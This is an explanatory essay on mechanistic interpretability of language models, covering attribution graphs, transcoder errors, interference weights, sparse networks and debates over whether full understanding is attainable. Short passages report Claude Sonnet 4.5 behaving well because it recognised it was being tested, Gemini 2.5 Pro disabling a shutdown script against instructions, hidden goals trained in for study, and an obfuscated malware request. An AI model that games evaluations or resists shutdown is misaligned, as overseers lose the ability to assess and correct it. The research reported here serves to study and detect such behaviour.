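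Something similar happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active after the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers and showed that they affect the model's answer, but had to search for these features separately and could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

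A graph with frozen attention would also omit most of the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues discovered. The circuit's S-inhibition heads act mainly by making later heads attend less to "John", but the graph would show "Mary" promoting "Mary". Strevens would accept an idealisation that removes only what makes no difference, but freezing attention sometimes removes the whole explanation.

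In the real model, making one feature much stronger enlarges the residual stream, and the rescaling step then weakens everything else in it. The surrogate lacks this adjustment because its divisors are frozen, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why it mispredicts the size of changes.

Error nodes mark what is missing from the graph, but they can't be interpreted, and they have no inputs to trace. The researchers tried to explain why Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the path back from the refusal ended there. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to use these graphs to examine attacks on a model, since attackers deliberately write unusual prompts.

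The graphs also show only active features, although a mechanism can work by keeping a feature inactive. Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to say it can't answer a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph for a prompt about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works well once someone suspects what to compare, but a single graph doesn't show that anything is missing.

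Even the cross-layer design, which makes the graphs readable, can misrepresent the model. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the small model answers "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path through features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merges these features into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph reaches the same answer as the model through different steps.

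### Units that depend on the dictionary

The quality of a graph's nodes is limited by the dictionary of features they come from. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because of it, and they found no automatic method that covered every case they needed.

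In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues investigated whether a sparse autoencoder with the right dictionary size finds the true set of features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could replace features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that many features were combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, divided into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units, because small dictionaries are incomplete and the entries in large ones aren't basic. They advised choosing a size to suit the task, much as Williams and colleagues defend choosing between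 organs and cells.

A graph can be true even if its units can be divided further. For example, "Texas" remains a useful unit if it divides into "state", "southern" and "American", as long as those parts act together in the prompt. But two researchers using different dictionaries could draw different graphs of the same output, and neither could use the method to show that their graph has the right parts.

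Larger dictionaries may not remove all of the errors. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the error of sparse autoencoders, which is the part of a model's activations that the features leave out, sometimes called "dark matter". A linear formula could predict about half of the error, and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size, from the original activation alone. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. If so, a larger dictionary won't capture some of the error, and researchers will need another way to describe it. The error also affects performance. OpenAI reported in 2024 that running GPT-4 through a 16-million-feature autoencoder was like using a model trained with a tenth of the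 compute.

Labeling features introduces errors that the scores don't measure. Addition shows this well because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. A "lookup" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

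Before these tests, the researchers had labelled the addition features from examples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, which is a different step in the calculation. Most features in a language model have no table of 10,000 cases to check them against, and labels like "harmful request" probably contain larger mistakes.

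### Why separate graphs don't form one account

A library of graphs would be useful if the same mechanism looked the same in every graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the graphs for three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found 27 features in the parts of the graphs that seemed independent of language. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, which is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but only ten appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Someone who compared only the pruned graphs would have underestimated how much the prompts have in common.

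A deeper problem is that the weight w_st between two features includes the effect of the attention pattern frozen from one prompt, so it may differ on another. Averaging many graphs would give typical weights for those prompts, but it wouldn't show when the weights change or predict them for a new prompt. A global account would have to calculate the attention patterns instead of copying them from the original model.

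Ameisen and colleagues tried to avoid this by studying only the influence that passes directly through the residual stream. The weight of this influence between two features is the same on every prompt, and equals the match between the direction in which one feature writes and the direction in which the other reads. Many of the largest weights made no sense, partly because features that never occur together can still have large weights between them, a problem called interference. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of the meaningless connections. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so this method discards the inhibitory connection between them.

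The approach succeeded for addition. When the researchers restricted the features to those active on sums, most of the remaining connections were interpretable, and they led from the two numbers through the lookup features to the answer. This result integrates 10,000 prompts and shows that the obstacle isn't the same everywhere. But the researchers knew in advance which prompts belonged together and could measure every feature on all of them.

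A single graph does badly by the measures used for the smaller networks. It covers only one prompt. It leaves out the weights of individual neurons, because the transcoder replaces them, and the weights that determine where attention goes. Its residual error is often large, though the researchers do display it.

Whether an attribution graph compresses the model depends on whether we count the transcoder. The Dallas diagram is short, but it depends on a very large transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the resources needed for a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers and about 2.6 billion weights. Each feature needs a list of 2,304 numbers for reading and another for every layer it writes to, or roughly 67 billion numbers in total. The transcoder would be about 25 times as large as the model. It still helps because only a few of its features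 are active at a time, so a person studying one prompt can ignore the rest. A global account would have to cover all of them.

### Attention patterns and a shared workspace

Other researchers could soon make these graphs themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method for automating the labelling and grouping of features, which uses additional prompts to test what each feature responds to. The method worked on short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, but its developer had not yet run the interventions needed to show that the groups play their assigned roles.

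Explaining attention requires analysing pairs of features as well as labelling individual ones. A head computes how much position i attends to position j by comparing a signal from each. If each signal is a sum of features, their comparison is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, a feature for "Aunt" at the end could pair with a feature at "Sally" that marks a name following "Aunt". The analysis is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 235 active features at each position, there could be about 55,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of positions, and several heads may jointly produce the same behaviour.

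Harish Kamath, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic added such pairs to attribution graphs in July 2025 and returned to examples that the first graphs had failed to explain, including induction. The addition fixes the worst omission for individual prompts. However, the method still starts from the features active on one prompt, so it doesn't by itself produce a global account.

Gurnee and colleagues made a more ambitious claim about global structure in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude has something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to that theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, so that we can report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language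 models* (2026), for example, contrasts a deliberate plan about where to shop with the automatic control of posture and breathing.

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to look for a workspace. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. They use the lens to identify the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does so. They call these representations the J-space and locate it in a band of middle layers. According to their experiments, the model can report what is in the J-space, bring something into it on request and keep it there. The model also uses the J-space for unspoken intermediate reasoning steps, and many different later computations can use its contents.

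A common format for intermediate steps could help researchers integrate explanations of different behaviours. In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" is an unspoken intermediate step. If the model stores it in a common format, the computation that finds a state's capital and the one that finds its governor could use the same representation, and researchers would have to describe that representation only once. That is a better starting point than finding that two circuits share an attention head, because a shared head may do unrelated things in each.

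Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, examined the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model and concluded that the findings do not settle whether Claude has experiences. Both are useful checks, but neither independently repeats the main experiments.

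The workspace can be only part of a complete account because, according to the theory, most processing happens outside it. The lens also selects representations by their connection to words, so it could miss others that affect the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, the signal that records where a repeated name first occurred affects the answer but may not correspond to any word. Finding a shared store does not explain the computations that use it.

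## Reading every weight of a one-layer language model

An attribution graph describes how a model processes only one prompt. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to describe a model in a way that would hold for any text. They trained a language model small enough that they could list every connection between its tokens, features and outputs. Many of these connections made no sense, and some of the largest only made the model's predictions worse.

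The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million weights. Its residual stream is 256 numbers wide. It takes up to 1,024 tokens as input, from a vocabulary of 4,096. On text not used in training, its average loss was 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 8.32 for random guessing. A loss of 3.38 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 3 per cent, so this is a weak language model.

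### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The embedding gives each token a list of 256 numbers, and the unembedding has another list of 256 for each output. If we multiply the matching entries of a token's list and an output's list and add up the results, we get a virtual weight, which is the amount by which the token directly raises or lowers that output's score whenever it is the current token. The matrix product W_U W_E contains the virtual weights for all pairs, and the 256 numbers of the residual stream no longer appear in it. The product W_U W_O W_V W_E, which shows whether an attention head copies tokens, is also a table of virtual weights. These tables are the same for every text because this model, unlike most transformers, has no rescaling step.

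Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They counted both the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions as inputs, for a total of 5,120.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million |
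| Attended token or position to output, for four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, for four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention, for four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million. The last row determines where each head attends, which the first attribution graphs left out. Explanations of different behaviours are also easier to integrate than with separate circuits, since someone studying recipes and someone studying names would both read the same tables.

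Training can't separately set each of the 16.8 million virtual weights from tokens directly to outputs, because they all come from the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding. Changing one token's list of numbers to raise the score of a useful output also changes the scores of many other outputs.

### Why "IN" points to "utions"

Suppose a network only has to pass on unchanged the five features from the earlier example of five arrows in two dimensions. It needs a virtual weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. Because the five features share only two dimensions, each has weights of 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two, instead of 0. These unwanted connections are called interference weights.

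In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks of this type, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't have separated the two. Olah and colleagues suspect interference is the main obstacle to a global analysis of language models, and say avoiding it was their main reason for developing attribution graphs.

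Turner and colleagues found a clear case in which their language model predicts the right token even though none of the three routes to the output scores it highest. The training text includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the model correctly predicts the final "E" after "IN". The direct route from the current token and position scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the neurons score "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest combined score because it scores fairly well on all three routes.

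The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can't have helped with any prediction there. Training probably wouldn't have made it so large if each virtual weight could be set separately.

### Measuring effect and benefit

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues gave each one two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output, it is

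effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source (1 when a token is present, for example), p is the probability the model gives to the output, and E is an average over text. For other weights, the formula is ½ E[Var_p(a)]. Here a is the list of the weight's effects on all the output scores, and Var_p is their variance when each output counts in proportion to its probability. Both formulas approximate the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, here the predictions with and without the weight.

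A large weight can have very little effect. Suppose a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. When the weight's source is present, its effectiveness is ½ × 1 × 0.21, or about 0.1 nats. Another weight of 3 leads to a token with a probability of one in a million. Its effectiveness is only 0.0000045 nats, because the other routes have made that token so unlikely that raising its score barely changes the model's prediction.

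Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For weights that lead directly to an output, it is

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c],

where c is 1 if that output is the correct next token and 0 if it isn't. For the weight of 1 and the probability of 0.3, removal raises the loss by 0.79 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. If the probability stays the same, the weight is helpful overall only if the token is correct more than 21 per cent of the time.

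For the connection from "IN" to "utions", c is always 0 and the logarithm is always negative, so the weight is harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible endings in capital letters.

A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so measuring its average helpfulness takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They estimated overall helpfulness from a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens.

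### Helpful and harmful weights of every size

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights stay near the top.

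The scores were most useful for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Position has little net effect on this feature, although its largest positive weights from the current token or position come from positions. Positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so the largest weights alone could wrongly suggest that the feature tracks how far into the text the model is. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Both spaces and line breaks attend to earlier code such as "public", which pushes the feature to activate, and the negative weights stop it from activating at the spaces. This explanation covers when and why the feature activates, and it isn't tied to a single prompt.

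Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Effectiveness separated them better than size did, but only at the extremes. The least effective weights hardly affected the loss, those in the middle were a mix of both, and the most effective were nearly all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is reassuring for anyone looking for a model's most important connections, but it doesn't provide a clean way to remove the interference.

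### How much is left after pruning

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 45 per cent raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats. Removing 70 per cent raised it by 0.01, which is like lowering the probability of the right token by 1 per cent of its value, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07, which they round up to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective raised the loss much more.

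Pruning 85 per cent of the model's virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of ordinary weights in the original model. Keeping only 1 per cent, roughly the number of ordinary weights, made the model perform much worse. So the method makes the description longer, with too many entries for anyone to read, although each entry is easier to interpret than an ordinary weight.

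The helpful weights alone are too numerous to read. In the sample, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness. That figure means little by itself, because random errors around zero would also be positive about half the time. But tens of per cent remained after the researchers excluded every weight whose measured effect could have been zero. On that estimate, the model has tens of millions of helpful connections, many more than the 2.9 million weights that produce them.

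Most of those connections help very little, though. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent of virtual weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. The smaller set would contain about 8 million weights, less than three times as many as the original model. This is the study's most encouraging estimate, but it is based on only about 190 sampled weights. Finding every weight in that set would require measuring the helpfulness of all the virtual weights, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

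Adding up separate effects also ignores how weights work together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) deals with this by testing weights in sets. On a toy network with 128 × 128 virtual weights, its method separated useful weights from interference better than the other scores tested, and the best pruned network had a lower loss than the full one. The method would be worth trying on Turner and colleagues' model.

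As with Gao and Gao's circuit, outperforming the original model doesn't make an explanation more faithful, and the discarded connections may matter. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference contributes to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They think interference probably matters less for alignment than the useful weights do, but they aren't fully convinced that researchers can ignore it. Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a low-scoring weight could still matter on a prompt an attacker wrote to exploit it.

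### The transcoder's error and the choice of units

Turner and colleagues' expanded model matches the original's outputs exactly only because it includes a correction for the transcoder's errors, similar to the error nodes in Haiku's graphs. The correction isn't part of any virtual weight, and the researchers left it out of the effectiveness and helpfulness scores. So even before pruning, the 331 million weights don't fully account for the model's outputs.

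The error doesn't undermine the main finding. About 210 million of the virtual weights connect only tokens, positions, attention and outputs, and their values don't depend on the transcoder. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is one of them.

Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring these weights would give a much sparser model. They think the problem is the choice of tokens and features as units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections with different units. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. If any of 500 tokens that end a word can precede any of 2,000 that begin one, connecting every pair takes a million weights. Connecting each token to a single unit for "a new word starts here" would take only 2,500.

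A better basis made this kind of difference for the network that multiplies modulo 113. But mathematicians already knew the right transform for multiplication, and nobody has an equivalent for English text. Turner and colleagues' scores could help researchers recognise a better basis, since most of the weights in that basis would be safe to discard, but the scores don't show how to find one.

Turner and colleagues also say that their transcoder has several features with mixed meanings, and that the attention heads probably do too. Even with a sparse set of weights, they would have to explain how the routes compete, since raising one output's probability lowers the others'.

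### Deeper networks

Some evidence suggests that larger models also contain interference. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights larger than 99.9999 per cent of the rest, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers call this result suggestive, because a longer search might have found some of these features active together.

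Listing every connection in such a model would be much harder. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Information can also pass through one attention head and then another. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, it can go through any of 12 heads or skip them all. That gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from a token to the output, even without counting routes through neurons. Most large models also rescale the residual stream, so their routes aren't fixed products of matrices.

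A less ambitious method has worked on models with up to about two billion weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considered only a feature's unusually large virtual weights, then ran the model to check that the tokens identified this way activated the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. The weights alone could be misleading for features that depend on context, so the researchers also had to study activations.

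Researchers can also train a model to have few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. The circuits they found were unusually easy to understand, but the models were less capable and hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Drori found that circuits in such models can be small and readable without being faithful.

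Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many individual weights have a short description that holds across all the training text. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers then removed the weight. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. On new text, about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had rules that reliably passed, as did 10 per cent in another sparse model. The figure was only 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4 per cent in a small Pythia model. Even a successful rule specifies only when a weight matters,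 so a researcher would still have to work out what the weight does.

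## Google DeepMind's change of aim in 2025 and the dispute over full understanding

Neel Nanda, the first author of the study that reverse engineered a network trained on modular addition, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it no longer aims to reverse engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and uses whatever method works on them. The team calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

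The Google DeepMind team argued that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while anything close to complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. It also thought that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, which made slow research less attractive. It didn't claim that complete explanations are impossible or ask others to stop looking for them.

### Why DeepMind's team changed course

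The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation. It judged them by how closely they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it was unclear what a somewhat smaller error allowed anyone to do.

The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about. The team cut back on this research in March 2025.

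Its main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations, called a steering vector, that corresponded to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Features from autoencoders worked no better than this simple vector.

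This valuable result required almost no explanation of the network. Nobody had to know how the model recognises a test or which weights are involved. But the lack of explanation limits how the 8 per cent figure can be interpreted. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things too, so the figure doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

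In another case, DeepMind's team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

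The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that researchers choose because success would be evidence of progress towards a more distant goal. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team recommends trying prompts and other simple methods first, and reconsidering an exploratory project after about two weeks. It also wants a stronger justification for work on toy models and on GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not carry over to current models. This requirement would apply to most of the networks that researchers have explained well.

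Some critics replied that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepted that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they thought too many researchers were already doing it, because it is the work researchers enjoy most.

Proxy tasks test whether knowledge is useful, though, and a researcher can pass one with a steering vector while leaving nearly every weight unexplained. The change of aim is therefore a judgement about what is worth a researcher's time, and doesn't show that complete explanations can't exist.

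### The claim that full understanding is unattainable

A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the older aim, went further, arguing that no person can hold enough detail to fully understand an AI system, if full understanding means being able to answer any question about it without handing the question to another machine. Even with plenty of time to look up the details relevant to each question, the person could be certain of an answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would again require all the detail.

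We could also settle for answers that are probably right by assuming, as the Alignment Research Center does, that the unexamined parts contain no further structure. The commenter was once more optimistic about this approach. But the unexamined parts often matter. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, some attention heads take over when others fail, and some work against the right answer. The commenter also doubted that such a modest aim differs from the pragmatic one.

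Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had already made an argument based on compression in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but researchers want a detailed explanation that is short enough to grasp, ideally about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that if such a short explanation existed, the model itself could probably be far smaller and simpler. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

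Their conditional fits the modular addition network rather well, since a one-line program can replace it. But people may only discover a short program by training a large network and then explaining it, so a short explanation wouldn't show that the large network was unnecessary. Requiring the explanation to fit in a paragraph is also too strict. A thousand long books take up about a gigabyte of text, only a thousandth of a terabyte, and people can make use of a library that size.

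Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. A summary loses these cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones. A good example is the scrambled malware request that Haiku's attribution graph couldn't explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified performed worse after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Researchers would find patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet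 4.5 worked in much the same way, so DeepMind's team and these critics now favour similar tools.

### A theorem about short, exact explanations

Some functions have no short description. A function of three yes-or-no inputs gives a yes or a no for each of the 8 possible input combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Only 31 strings have four or fewer binary digits, including the empty string. In any fixed language, each string describes at most one function, so at least 225 of the functions need five or more digits.

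The shortage gets worse very quickly as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs there are 2^1,048,576 functions, but there are only about 2^24,000 possible pages of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, so almost none of the functions have a description that fits on a page.

This doesn't show which functions they are. "Yes if an odd number of inputs are yes" is a short, exact description whether there are 20 inputs or 2,000. Similarly, one line of arithmetic produces the whole table of answers to the 12,769 modular addition questions, while a random table of answers would take about 87,000 bits to write down.

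Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to connect this kind of argument to AI systems that work well. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the system's environment is complex, the system performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the system's output probabilities from it, to any precision. They leave interpretability undefined and use the fact that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much.

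Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the system gives to the right output y for the input x. Let C(y | x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, then, ignoring a logarithmic term and a constant,

ℓ − log₂ Q(y | x) ≥ C(y | x).

Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q and use it to build a code in which y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the coded output together form a program that produces y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Suppose the right output has a complexity of 1,000 bits. The explanation then needs at least about 800 bits if the system gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and at least about 1,000 if the system is certain of it.

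Suzuki and Wang conclude that we should give up complete faithfulness, because language and images are complex and nobody wants a bad system or an unreadable explanation. They recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always contain a copy of y and print it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than one of the system's outputs. The required length is almost zero for Hinton's pedestrian detector, which answers yes or no, and at most about 500 words for a chatbot that writes 500-word replies. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, which can't be shorter than an explanation for one input, apart from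 a constant, but this gives the same low minimum length.

The limit could be higher if the explanation also has to reproduce the network's activations, which Suzuki and Wang say we can count as part of the output, because a list of activations may be far longer than a reply. The counting argument is a better reason for pessimism about global explanations, but it concerns typical functions, and a trained network isn't a function drawn at random. They also admit that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so they have to assume it is large.

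Even if Suzuki and Wang's conclusion is correct, several kinds of explanation remain possible. Their theorem doesn't cover approximate explanations, such as the account of the modular addition network, and they leave those to future work. They also note that an exact explanation may be achievable for a simpler surrogate model, if people accept its worse performance.

Explanations can also be long, since a person doesn't have to read all of one at once. An engineer can understand how the 6502 chip adds two numbers and examine an adder's transistors only when something goes wrong. A computer can check the parts that nobody reads, as with Gross and colleagues' proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers. This answers part of the commenter's objection, because a machine can sometimes rule out hidden interference without a person holding all the detail in mind. But computer checking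 has worked only for very small networks, and an important exception can still go unnoticed in a layer of the explanation that nobody examines.

### Leo Gao's case for continuing

Gao, a researcher at OpenAI giving his personal view, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few of its values. Each printout gives a little information and may mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, so the programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once. He expects full understanding to have the same advantage when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

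Gao also thinks that understanding stays useful for longer. Future systems will probably differ from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. This is a persuasive reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't make it any more achievable, and Gao says it might not be possible.

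His reply to DeepMind's complaint about measurement is stronger. Researchers can already test their explanations more strictly than they usually do. They can predict when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with the predicted ones, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the replacements shouldn't affect the model's performance. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. The zero shows where the field stands, but it helps researchers improve their methods only if some slightly easier test produces a useful score.

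As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, with recent circuits from OpenAI. The new circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours he considers roughly as complex.

### Networks with one weight in a thousand

The new circuits come from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They start with an ordinary network and increase the share of zeroed weights over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then takes input from only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which strongly discourages the network from spreading one concept over many of them.

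The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over general training text, which is a slightly stricter test than Wang and colleagues' use of averages over similar sentences. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

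The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections in total, so even in this example the explanation leaves out 32 of them.

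Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. In an invented example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand.

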